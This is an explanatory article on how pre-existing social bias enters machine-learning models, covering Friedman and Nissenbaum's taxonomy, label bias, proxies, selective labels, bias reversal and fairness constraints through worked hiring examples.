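# Pre-existing bias in AI systems: how social institutions, practices and attitudes become part of learned models

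## Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Pre-existing bias is unfair, systematic disadvantage that exists in society independently of a computer system and becomes part of that system. For example, a bank's staff may have long turned away applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the bank then installs a program that marks down applicants from those neighbourhoods, the program has the same bias. This matters for artificial intelligence because most current AI systems learn from records of what people decided or wrote, and much of that was unfair.

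The term "pre-existing bias" comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which sorts biases by their origin. The paper's other two categories are technical bias, which comes from technical limits or design choices, and emergent bias, which appears only when people use a system, often because the users or their society have changed since it was designed.

This worry predates Friedman and Nissenbaum's work. In an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a computer system for the Bank of America in the early 1950s. Weizenbaum described how computerised banking let large institutions entrench their existing hierarchies. The philosopher Langdon Winner later argued that technology is not neutral and that it harms already disadvantaged people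 most. Friedman and Nissenbaum added a way to identify the source of unfairness in a particular program.

### What counts as a biased system

In its loosest sense, bias is a slant. A shopper who passes over bruised fruit is biased in this sense but does nothing wrong. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on conceptual problems in the field, points out that statisticians and machine-learning engineers also use the word as a technical term with no moral content. Friedman and Nissenbaum used it in a moral sense, calling a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

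Their example is an automated credit advisor, which would be biased if it gave poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has nothing to do with creditworthiness. Turning down people who consistently fail to pay their bills would not be bias, because a lender has good reason to avoid them.

A random glitch might corrupt the file of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. That applicant suffers an injustice, but the advisor is unreliable rather than biased, because the glitch could have happened to anyone and a second one would be no more likely to hit the same group.

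During the 1991 Gulf War, a software error made the US Patriot missile defence system less accurate the longer it ran. The system used an internal clock to predict an incoming missile's position, and the calculation lost precision with running time. Friedman and Nissenbaum connect the error with the deaths of at least 28 Americans at Dhahran. Although the error was systematic, they did not call it bias because it involved no unfairness between people.

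Applying the definition therefore requires a moral judgement as well as a measurement. An analyst can show that a credit program scores some surnames lower than others, but deciding whether the grounds are unreasonable also requires judgements about lending and fairness.

### The three kinds, on their own cases

Friedman and Nissenbaum divided pre-existing bias into individual and societal bias. Individual bias comes from a person with real influence over the design, such as a client who writes racial prejudice into the specification for loan software. Societal bias comes from organisations, institutions or the wider culture. Either kind can enter a system deliberately or unnoticed, even when everyone involved means well. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) applied the scheme to language technology and stressed societal bias, writing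 that gender bias is especially likely to come from historical and cultural context.

Friedman and Nissenbaum applied the scheme to several systems, including the programme that matches American medical graduates with their first hospital posts. Students and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm produces the match. Critics had made three complaints about the programme, and applying the scheme leads to a different conclusion about each.

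Critics complained that the algorithm favoured hospitals over students. Suppose student A prefers City Hospital and student B prefers County Hospital, but City prefers B and County prefers A. Two matches are stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In one, both students get their first choice, and in the other, both hospitals do. In such cases, the algorithm chose the match that the hospitals preferred. Friedman and Nissenbaum classed this as pre-existing bias because hospitals had an advantage over applicants before the computer was introduced, and the algorithm preserved it.

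The complaint about married couples, by contrast, concerned emergent bias, which arose because the population changed while the algorithm stayed the same. When the match began in the 1950s, few women studied medicine, and hardly any pair of graduates needed two posts in the same city. Later many did, and a procedure that placed people one at a time served them badly.

Rural hospitals also did systematically poorly in the match, but Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count this as bias. Students tended to rank those hospitals lower, the match followed their preferences, and it is reasonable to let graduates say where they want to work.

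The classification of the bias against couples as emergent is open to dispute. A profession that admitted few women was itself unfair, and one could say that the designers built that unfairness into the system when they assumed that every applicant was a single person with a single career. On that reading, the bias was there from the beginning and only became visible later.

Their example of purely technical bias was a scheduler for time-sharing computers, 1960s machines on which many people shared one processor. A new job ran for a short slice of time. If it did not finish, it dropped to a lower queue and waited until no new jobs remained. Someone editing a document got quick responses, but on a busy day someone with a long calculation could wait for hours. This disadvantage came from a scarce processor and the rule for sharing it, not from any existing prejudice against people with long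 calculations.

The British Nationality Act program, by contrast, had little wrong in its engineering. Its developers translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules so that a computer could work out who was a citizen. Under the Act as it then stood, a British mother could pass on citizenship to her child whether or not she was married, while a British father could do so only if the child was legitimate. The program reproduced that distinction because the law contained it. Translating the Act more accurately would not have removed the bias, and a program that departed from the Act would have given people wrong advice about their legal position.

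### What changed when systems began to learn

In those cases people wrote the rules. Friedman and Nissenbaum also imagined a loan program that marks down applicants from "undesirable" districts. Somebody has to decide that such a program should count an address against an applicant, and an investigator could look for that decision in the specification or ask whoever made it.

A system that learns from data need not contain any such decision. For example, a company might want software to sort job applications and have ten years of old ones on file. Its engineers run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until a formula using them reproduces the past applicants' outcomes as closely as possible. The formula and the adjusted numbers together are the model. Each piece of information the model receives about an applicant, such as a degree or a postcode, is a feature. The recorded outcome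 it learns to predict, here "hired" or "not hired", is the label.

If managers in those ten years preferred men to equally good women, the label reflects that preference as well as the applicants' merit, and the training procedure cannot separate the two. When the gap between the recorded outcome and the quality it stands for differs between groups, it is called label bias, and researchers have since built formal models of it. Deleting the column for sex may not help much, because other features, such as membership of a women's sports club or a career break of some years, carry much of the same information. Features that indirectly reveal something about group membership are called proxies.

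So a bias that someone once had to write into a program can now enter through records kept for other purposes. The personnel office stored those applications to run a company, and the managers who made the decisions may have left before anyone thought of training a model. The loan program's rule about addresses could arise the same way. If past loan officers refused people from certain districts, a model that predicts their decisions will give weight to the address, and its developers may never learn that it does.

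With language models, the systems behind chatbots, more steps separate the unfair act from the model. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The "label" at each step is the next piece of text, so everyone whose writing is in the collection contributes to what the model learns. Post-training then uses examples, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model answers, so the attitudes of a much smaller group of people can also enter the model. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, raises the question of discriminatory harassment through the case of a customer-support chatbot that a team builds on a model pre-trained on billions of data points from the internet. Such a chatbot could reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote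 the text even if nobody on the team shares them.

The vocabulary has also changed. Leslie and colleagues write of "pre-existing or historical discrimination", and other authors use "historical bias" or "societal bias" for roughly what Friedman and Nissenbaum meant. "Historical" suggests that the unfairness is over, but the 1996 definition covers any bias that exists independently of the system, and "usually" before it. That includes a prejudice that spread last year, if a model learns it from last year's text. "Societal" originally named only half of the category, and it leaves out individual bias, such as a client's private dislike.

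### Measuring a disparity

A common first check on a model that selects people is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring model passes 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, auditors can divide scoring rates in the same way.

The usual threshold is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US employment guidelines. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not.

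The ratio can mean very little when the numbers are small. If an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 1 of 5 women, the women's ratio is 0.67. If the employer had hired one more woman, women would have had the higher rate, and the men's ratio would have been 0.75, below the 0.80 threshold. With large numbers, the ratio can be above the threshold even when the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a model passes 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. The agencies can still find adverse impact in such a case if the difference also matters in practice, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying.

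Under the guidelines, an employer can still defend a selection procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, for instance by showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. This roughly matches the two halves of Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition. The ratio gives evidence of a systematic difference, and the validation study addresses whether the grounds are reasonable. The study is only as reliable as its measure of job performance, and supervisors' ratings can have the same bias as the original hiring.

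The rule's official standing is now in doubt, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions through liability for "disparate impact". This is the American term for disproportionate harm to one group from a neutral-looking practice, which British lawyers call indirect discrimination. In July, the US Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. The commission also planned to withdraw the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that month that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact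 Guidance*.

A ratio of 0.70 describes outcomes, and any of the three kinds of bias could have produced it. Past managers may have been unfair. The engineers may have chosen a model too crude to handle unusual careers, which are more common among women. Or the company may have trained the model on applicants for one job and used it for another.

### Where a researcher has to look

To show that the managers are to blame, a researcher has to look outside the system, at the hiring records and at independent evidence of what a fair record would have looked like, such as the later performance of people who were hired elsewhere. This is harder than testing software because the evidence is old and incomplete, and often nobody recorded the most important information, which is how good the rejected applicants would have been.

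To find technical bias, a researcher examines the design, including the measurements, the type of model and the error that the engineers chose to reduce. The researcher can often alter one of these, hold the data fixed and see whether the disparity changes. Emergent bias comes from a mismatch between the system and the people and circumstances it is applied to. The old records and the code are not enough to find it, so the researcher also has to observe the system in use, perhaps for years.

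Stańczak and Augenstein, following the 1996 paper, write that one can almost always identify pre-existing and technical bias when a system is created or put into service, while emergent bias comes later. Early identification was possible for the nationality program because anyone could compare its rules with the statute. It is much harder for a language model. The bias is in the text before training starts, but no one can read billions of documents, and inspecting the model's numbers does not reveal what they mean. Researchers usually find the bias by testing the finished product, and then have to work backwards to its source.

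The three kinds of bias also differ in who can correct them. Engineers can remedy technical bias by changing the queue or buying a faster processor. Correcting emergent bias requires the organisation that runs the system to notice that its users have changed, though designers can help by anticipating likely settings and stating where the product should not be used. Engineers can avoid passing on pre-existing bias, for example by choosing a different label, but they cannot end it at the source. In the case of the nationality system, the power to amend the Act lay with Parliament rather than the programmers.

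These differences matter most when somebody tries to infer the source of a bias from the outputs alone. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* that two situations calling for quite different judgements about fairness can have the same joint statistics of inputs, model and outputs, so no metric computed from those statistics can distinguish them. A researcher needs a causal account of how the data arose, or a dynamic account of how the system changes its surroundings. One way to get such an account is to run experiments that vary the data, the algorithm and the setting separately.

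### The objection that data gets all the attention

Dobbe and colleagues argued that most research on fairness in machine learning had focused too narrowly on how models inherit pre-existing bias from training data. This focus led researchers to study harms of allocation, such as a refused loan, more than harms of representation, where a system portrays a group in a way that lowers its standing. It also overlooked how a system, once in use, changes the world that will supply its next data. Researchers have favoured pre-existing bias partly because it is convenient to study. They can analyse bias in a given dataset with statistics, whereas studying technical and emergent bias requires knowledge of the particular setting, such as a hospital or court.

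Birhane makes a similar criticism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. She writes that people often present data as "the sole culprit", so much so that "bias in, bias out" has become a slogan. This focus on data is at odds with the 1996 scheme, in which Friedman and Nissenbaum separated three sources of bias so that nobody would stop after checking one. They wanted any system that society uses to be judged on freedom from bias as well as reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

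The complaint accurately describes where researchers put their effort, which is narrow even within pre-existing bias. Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed 304 papers and found that most treated gender as binary and worked in a single language, usually English or another with plentiful data. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, reports similarly narrow, gender-centred conceptions of bias.

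Pre-existing bias is different from bias in data, though the complaint tends to treat them as the same thing. Social prejudice can enter a project before there is any data. Leslie and colleagues list agenda setting and problem selection among the entry points. For example, a city that commissions software to predict street crime, but none to predict wage theft by employers, has made a choice about whom to watch. Developers also introduce some faults in data themselves. Birhane's example is the blocklist, a list of words used to filter offensive pages out of a training collection. Such lists also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including the language in which LGBTQI+ communities discuss sexual health. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this is largely technical bias, even though it is in the dataset.

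The categories also overlap. *Fuck the Algorithm* calls the taxonomy a good starting point but too coarse for current debates, and gives an example that fits two categories. Some people cannot use a system as its designers expected because society has distributed technological resources unequally. This is pre-existing bias, because the inequality existed before the system, and also emergent bias, because the designers misjudged their users. The two classifications suggest different remedies.

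Predictive policing can involve all three kinds of bias. A police department trains a model on arrest records to predict where crimes will happen. If officers have patrolled some districts more heavily than others, the records overstate crime there, which is a pre-existing bias. The developers also chose to use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Because this is a design choice, Dobbe and colleagues classify label bias as technical bias. The department then sends patrols where the model predicts crime, the patrols make more arrests, and those arrests are added to the data. This feedback loop can increase surveillance of a neighbourhood regardless of its true crime rate, which makes it an emergent bias. When tracing unfairness, it helps to ask separately where a disadvantage began and which decision let it into the model. Here it began with unequal policing, which the developers did not create,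 though a better label might have kept it out of the model.

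## How social patterns enter labels, features and samples

Suppose a company has files on 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 in each group were qualified for the job. Its managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A, 60% of the qualified applicants from B and nobody unqualified. The files therefore record 400 hires from A and 300 from B, an impact ratio of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The company now trains a model on these files to help choose among next year's applicants, who resemble the past applicants.

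The groups are equally qualified, so the whole gap comes from the managers. How much of that gap carries over to next year's applicants depends on what the model predicts, which features it has and how the company turns scores into decisions.

### Past decisions as labels

The easiest label to use is the managers' decision. If the model's inputs include qualification and group, it will reproduce the managers' hiring rates, scoring qualified applicants from A at 0.8, qualified applicants from B at 0.6 and everyone else at 0.

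If the company recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, it recommends all 1,000 qualified applicants and the gap disappears. If it has only 500 places and fills them from the top of the ranking, all 500 go to applicants from A and none to applicants from B, although the managers used to hire 300 people from B. The model and its labels are the same in both cases.

The cut-off worked only because the managers had hired more than half of the qualified applicants from B. If they had hired 40%, every qualified applicant from B would score 0.4 and fall below the cut-off.

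### A convenient measure in place of the quality wanted

Most employers would rather predict good work than their managers' past choices. But good work isn't recorded directly, so the company has to use a measure such as customer ratings. Suppose the managers were fair and 80% of the qualified people in each group do good work, but customers withhold a good rating from a quarter of the good workers in group B. The share of qualified people labelled as good workers is then 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, as before.

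*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses two common cases in which a proxy replaces the outcome of interest. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their risk tools predict who will be arrested. Hospitals trying to find the patients who need the most care often have data only on spending, and using spending to stand in for need led one widely used American algorithm to favour white patients.

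With such a label, extra information can make a model worse at its real task. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two hypothetical people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. Yet they are also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but makes its predictions of crime less accurate.

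Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that feature. Only the first correlation can be calculated from the data. When they tried the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, they had to simulate the offending because there was no record of it. Whether to include location then depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods and crime.

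As developers usually expect, more information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise. The problem arises when the errors follow a social pattern.

### Real inequality in accurate features

Sometimes every entry in the files is correct. Suppose the managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from both groups, but only 375 applicants from B were qualified, because schools in B's districts do not teach a subject the job requires. The files again show 400 hires from A and 300 from B. The model gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, it recommends all of them, 500 from A and 375 from B, so the impact ratio is still 0.75.

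Here the disadvantage enters through the qualification field, so neither deleting the group field nor labelling more carefully would change anything. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an Austrian algorithm that may work partly in this way. The public employment service used it to score job seekers' prospects, and it gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. If employers did hire these people less often, the scores could have been accurate. Whether such an accurate model counts as biased is both a moral and a statistical question.

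### Proxies

In the earlier example, managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants in one group and 60% in the other. If the company deletes the group field, and no other feature carries information about group, the model gives every qualified applicant the same score, the average hiring rate of 700 / 1,000 = 0.7. A company with 500 places would have to draw lots among them, and each group would get about 250 places.

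The data now also include a postcode where 90% of A and 10% of B live, whatever their qualifications. The qualified people there are 450 from A and 50 from B. The managers hired 360 and 30 of them respectively, so the score for that postcode is 390 / 500 = 0.78. The other 50 qualified people from A and 450 from B live elsewhere. The managers hired 40 and 270 of them, so the score there is 310 / 500 = 0.62. The 500 places therefore go to all the qualified people in the higher-scoring postcode, 450 from A and 50 from B.

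Scoring applicants by postcode also harms some people in A. If the managers had hired 40% of the qualified applicants from B, the score outside the favoured postcode would be 0.44. A cut-off of 0.5 would then exclude 450 qualified people from B and 50 from A. The 50 from A would be excluded because of prejudice against their neighbours from B.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how far such effects occur in real data. They measured proxy strength by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other features. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The postcode above would score 0.90. In Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income, the features scored 0.93 for gender, and in a set of chest X-rays the images scored 0.998.

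They then flipped some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, but only in the training data. In Adult, the model trained on the original data had a gap of 0.08 between men and women in its chance of recognising a high earner. Flipping a fifth of the labels raised the gap to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. For the X-rays, the same changes raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09 and 0.48. The managers' preference in the hiring example is similar in size to flipping a fifth of the labels, since B lost a quarter of the hires it would have had at A's rate. In two datasets with weak proxies, scoring below 0.7, even flipping all of these labels made no statistically significant difference. This fits the calculation in the hiring example, where a model that cannot detect the group spreads the effect of the biased labels over everyone.

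Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether had much less effect. The gap grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons, to 0.21 for gender in Adult and 0.06 for the X-rays. *Fuck the Algorithm* points out that adding people from a missing group is the right remedy when their absence is the only bias, but it is a poor one when their labels are also wrong. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, Ceccon and colleagues usually found a smaller gap after leaving the group out than after including it, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

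The test data in these experiments were "unbiased" only in that nobody had altered them. The original labels may already have been unfair, so the experiments measure what happens to bias that researchers add, not how much bias the data already contained.

### Text and images that some groups produce about others

A language model's training text also contains people's judgements of one another, even though it has no column marked "hired". Suppose that writers describing qualified people call those from A "talented" 80% of the time and those from B 60% of the time. A model that learns to predict the next word will learn those two rates. The rates reflect how the writers describe people, and people in B may have written very little of the text. If the company then asks the model to summarise applications, the writers' habits can affect applicants they never met.

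Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, list societal prejudice and human subjectivity as separate sources of bias. Generative models are exposed to societal prejudice mainly in pre-training and to human subjectivity mainly in post-training.

Annotators, the people who label text or images for training, can also outvote a group on matters that concern it. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), developers in language technology typically combine annotators' labels by majority vote, assuming that each item has one true label. Suppose three annotators from group B find a remark about B insulting, and seven from group A do not. The label will be "not insulting", and the final dataset won't record the disagreement.

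Bias is harder to trace in internet text than in the hiring files. The company has a list of everyone who applied and can count the qualified people its managers rejected, but there is no similar list of the people whom internet writers failed to praise.

### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

Even if the company finds a fair measure of job performance, it has that measure only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it arises whenever a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Similarly, lenders don't find out whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a loan.

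Even a complete dataset can be a selective sample. *Fuck the Algorithm* gives the example of a dataset of everyone convicted of a crime. Police and judges choose whom to stop, whom to suspect and whose testimony to believe, so the people in the dataset are not a random sample of those who commit crimes.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to check fairness on the accepted people alone, and the hiring example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the managers interviewed the qualified applicants and kept no notes. In each group, 300 interviewed well, and 90% of them would do well in the job. Another 100 gave a middling interview, and 70% would do well. The last 100 interviewed badly, and 50% would do well. Overall, 78% of the qualified people in each group would do well.

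The managers hired the best 400 from A, which took in the middling interviews. From B they hired only the 300 who interviewed well. The company can now train its model on any of three labels:

| Label | Score, qualified A | Score, qualified B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired or not | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Did well, using only the people hired | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Did well, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 0.68 | 0.54 |
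| True share who would do well | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With the second label, the ranking reverses and all 500 places go to B. The managers' prejudice has made B look better, because people from B had to meet a higher standard to get into the data.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that this is a general pattern and named it bias reversal. The more prejudiced the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group. Their result requires that the outcome is visible only for people the decision-maker selected. It also requires that the decision-maker discriminates by taste, meaning they hold one group to a higher standard as if its members cost more to hire, and that they know something relevant that the data do not contain, such as the interviews.

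The proof splits the model's score for a group into two parts:

score = true average + average unrecorded advantage of the people selected

Raising the bar for B increases the second part without changing the true average. In the example, the scores are 0.78 + 0.07 = 0.85 for A and 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90 for B. Without the interviews, the second part would be zero for both groups and there would be nothing to reverse.

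Rambachan and Roth also proved that the model inherits the prejudice if its label is the decision itself (the first row of the table), or if the developers fill in missing outcomes as zeros (the third row). In both cases the prejudice changes the label, whereas with the second label it changes only who is in the sample.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which covered over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. In policing, prejudice lowers the bar for searching people from the disfavoured group, so more low-risk people from that group enter the data. They built artificial datasets by deleting searches according to rules with different amounts of bias against African Americans, and they hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the bias increased, a model of who was carrying contraband, trained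 only on the remaining searches, put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models of who would be searched put more of them there. The exercise confirms that the mechanism works with realistic features, but not that real officers behave this way, because they set the selection rules themselves.

The theorem assumes that the outcome is measured fairly, which is its weakest condition in practice. If supervisors in the example failed to credit one in ten good performers from B, the score for B would drop from 0.90 to 0.81, below A's 0.85, and A would again rank above B. Bias reversal also doesn't make the scores accurate, since 0.85 and 0.90 are both above the true 0.78, and B's score is further off. Deleting the group field has no effect if other features reveal the group completely, but if they reveal it only in part, the effect can go in either direction.

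The company could report a range instead of guessing how the people it rejected would have performed. Of the 500 qualified applicants in B, 270 did well and the performance of 200 is unknown, so the share who would do well is between 0.54 and 0.94. For A it is between 0.68 and 0.88. These ranges overlap so much that it is impossible to tell from the records which group would perform better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches exact answers only by assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of person had a real chance of selection. The unrecorded interviews violate the first assumption.

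### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

If the label has to be the managers' decision, a fairness rule can sometimes correct for their prejudice. Ordinary training selects the rule that disagrees with the labels least often. In the version where the managers hired only 40% of the qualified applicants from B, recommending only the qualified people from A produces 300 disagreements, 100 over people from A whom the managers rejected and 200 over people from B whom they hired. Recommending everyone qualified produces 400, so training selects the rule that excludes B.

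*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies training that must also satisfy equal opportunity, a condition from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Among the people labeled "hired", the model must recommend the same share from each group, so it can't recommend all of A's hires and none of B's. It can still recommend everyone qualified, with 400 disagreements, or nobody, with 600, or choose something in between, with an intermediate number. Training now picks everyone qualified, which is the right answer, without requiring an estimate of how prejudiced the managers were.

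This works because the managers rejected qualified people from B without regard to anything else in the files. The 200 they hired are therefore a representative sample of the qualified, so a rule that selects the same share of hires in both groups also selects the same share of qualified people.

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers labels that someone has flipped as well as people who are missing from the data. Let r be the share of the population that belongs to B, and η the chance that a person's true label differs from what the best possible rule predicts. Let ν be the share of B's positive labels that prejudice has turned negative. Finally, β₁ and β₀ are the shares of B's truly positive and truly negative cases that remain in the data. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if both of these hold:

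(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first inequality fails, training favors a model that recommends nobody, and if the second fails, it favors one that recommends everybody. The first term in each comes from A, whose unbiased labels help satisfy both inequalities. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, as long as some positive labels from B survive.

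In the hiring example, r is 0.5. The managers rejected 20% of the qualified people from A. If those rejections count as ordinary noise, η is 0.2 for qualified people, the only people the first inequality concerns. The inequality then fails once ν reaches 0.75, at which point managers hire only 20% of the qualified applicants from B.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, and those errors must be spread evenly. The records for A must be correct. The prejudice must affect members of B at random, so the result could fail if the managers mostly rejected people from B with foreign degrees. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Blum and Stangl concede that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to certain crimes that different groups commit about equally often, even though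 police arrest members of those groups at very different rates.

Similar constraints can fail. Equalized odds also requires the model to recommend the same share of the people whom managers did not hire in each group. In the 40% version, recommending everyone qualified means recommending 100 of the 600 unhired people in A (17%) and 300 of the 800 in B (38%). Equalized odds therefore rules out the right answer, because it counts recommending qualified people whom managers rejected as an error. Demographic parity, which requires equal recommendation rates, would allow the right answer in this example, but it can fail when prejudice has kept qualified people from B out of the files. If half of B's qualified people are missing, the right rule recommends only a third of the remaining people in B, compared with half of A, which violates demographic parity.

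Another approach is to give the hires from B more weight until they make up the same share of B's records as hires do of A's. Blum and Stangl show that this corrects either flipped labels or missing people, but not always both together. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified, managers wrongly reject half of those 100, and two thirds of the unqualified people never appear in the files. That leaves 200 records with 50 hires. The hired share is a quarter, the same as the qualified share of the original 400. If A's hired share is also a quarter, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people in B have the wrong label.

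Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient under Blum and Stangl's assumptions. They also relaxed some of those assumptions, for instance by letting the error rate vary from person to person up to a limit. They found exact conditions for demographic parity too. Their proof shows that this kind of bias changes the scores within B but not their order, so a qualified person from B still ranks above an unqualified one. Errors arise only in comparisons between B and A.

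All these remedies require the company to know roughly what kind of bias it has. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) makes this requirement explicit by having users write a probabilistic model of how the true labels or features became the biased ones. The company needs information from outside the files to build that model.

### Why the data alone cannot identify the cause

Several different histories could have produced the company's 400 hires from A and 300 from B:

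| What happened to B | Qualified applicants in B | Hires from B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers were prejudiced and hired 60% of the qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Poor schools left fewer people qualified, and managers hired 80% of them | 375 | 300 |
| A rival firm nearby hired 125 qualified people first, and managers hired 80% of the rest | 500 | 300 |

The first case is prejudice, the second is real disadvantage, and the third may be neither. If the files record only group and outcome, all three look the same. A reliable record of qualifications would distinguish the poor schools from the other two causes, but prejudice and the rival firm would still each appear as 300 hires from 500 qualified people. And if the managers decided who counted as qualified, a file with 375 qualified people in B could mean that they had overlooked another 125 qualified people.

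Adding features does not solve the problem unless someone knows what they mean and what caused them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* constructs two situations that no metric can distinguish, like those Dobbe and colleagues described. In one, the most accurate score combines something like a driving record with the person's group, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth alone, which differs between groups and directly affects whether people repay a loan. The first looks like profiling and the second does not, at least on its face. Yet the outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both.

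In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call discrimination "unresolved" if group membership influences a prediction through a path that the analyst has not accepted as legitimate. Berkeley, for instance, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall because women applied more often to competitive departments. An analyst who accepts choice of department as legitimate will see no unresolved discrimination along that path, but one who thinks that society steered women's choices may disagree. The researchers prove that even after the analyst has decided which paths are legitimate, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can in general determine whether the best predictor has unresolved discrimination.

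Data can sometimes show which variables influence which, if we assume that separate influences never cancel out exactly. The two situations in the example break that assumption. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors, so these are not freak cases. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) draws on a broader result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that observational data almost never determine what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances, for example if an applicant from B had belonged to A.

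So a researcher needs information from outside the files, most directly a second measurement that does not depend on the people suspected of bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study by Beckett and colleagues that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. For the company, a log of withdrawn applications would identify the rival firm, and an experiment with matched applications could test the managers directly.

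Differences between decision-makers can also help. If applicants reach managers more or less at random, and one manager hires nearly everyone qualified, that manager's files contain outcomes for people whom stricter colleagues would have rejected. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting patients' neurological recovery, discusses this strategy but instead uses experts' guesses for the uncertain cases, because treatment decisions determined which patients had an observed recovery outcome. These guesses are imperfect, and in a hiring case the experts might share the managers' prejudice.

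Evidence from outside a dataset can suggest that an arrest label is more biased for some offences than for others. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes more broadly that arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. That may well be true of the usual label, rearrest for any offence, because most arrests are for minor offences, even if it is much less true of arrests for violence.

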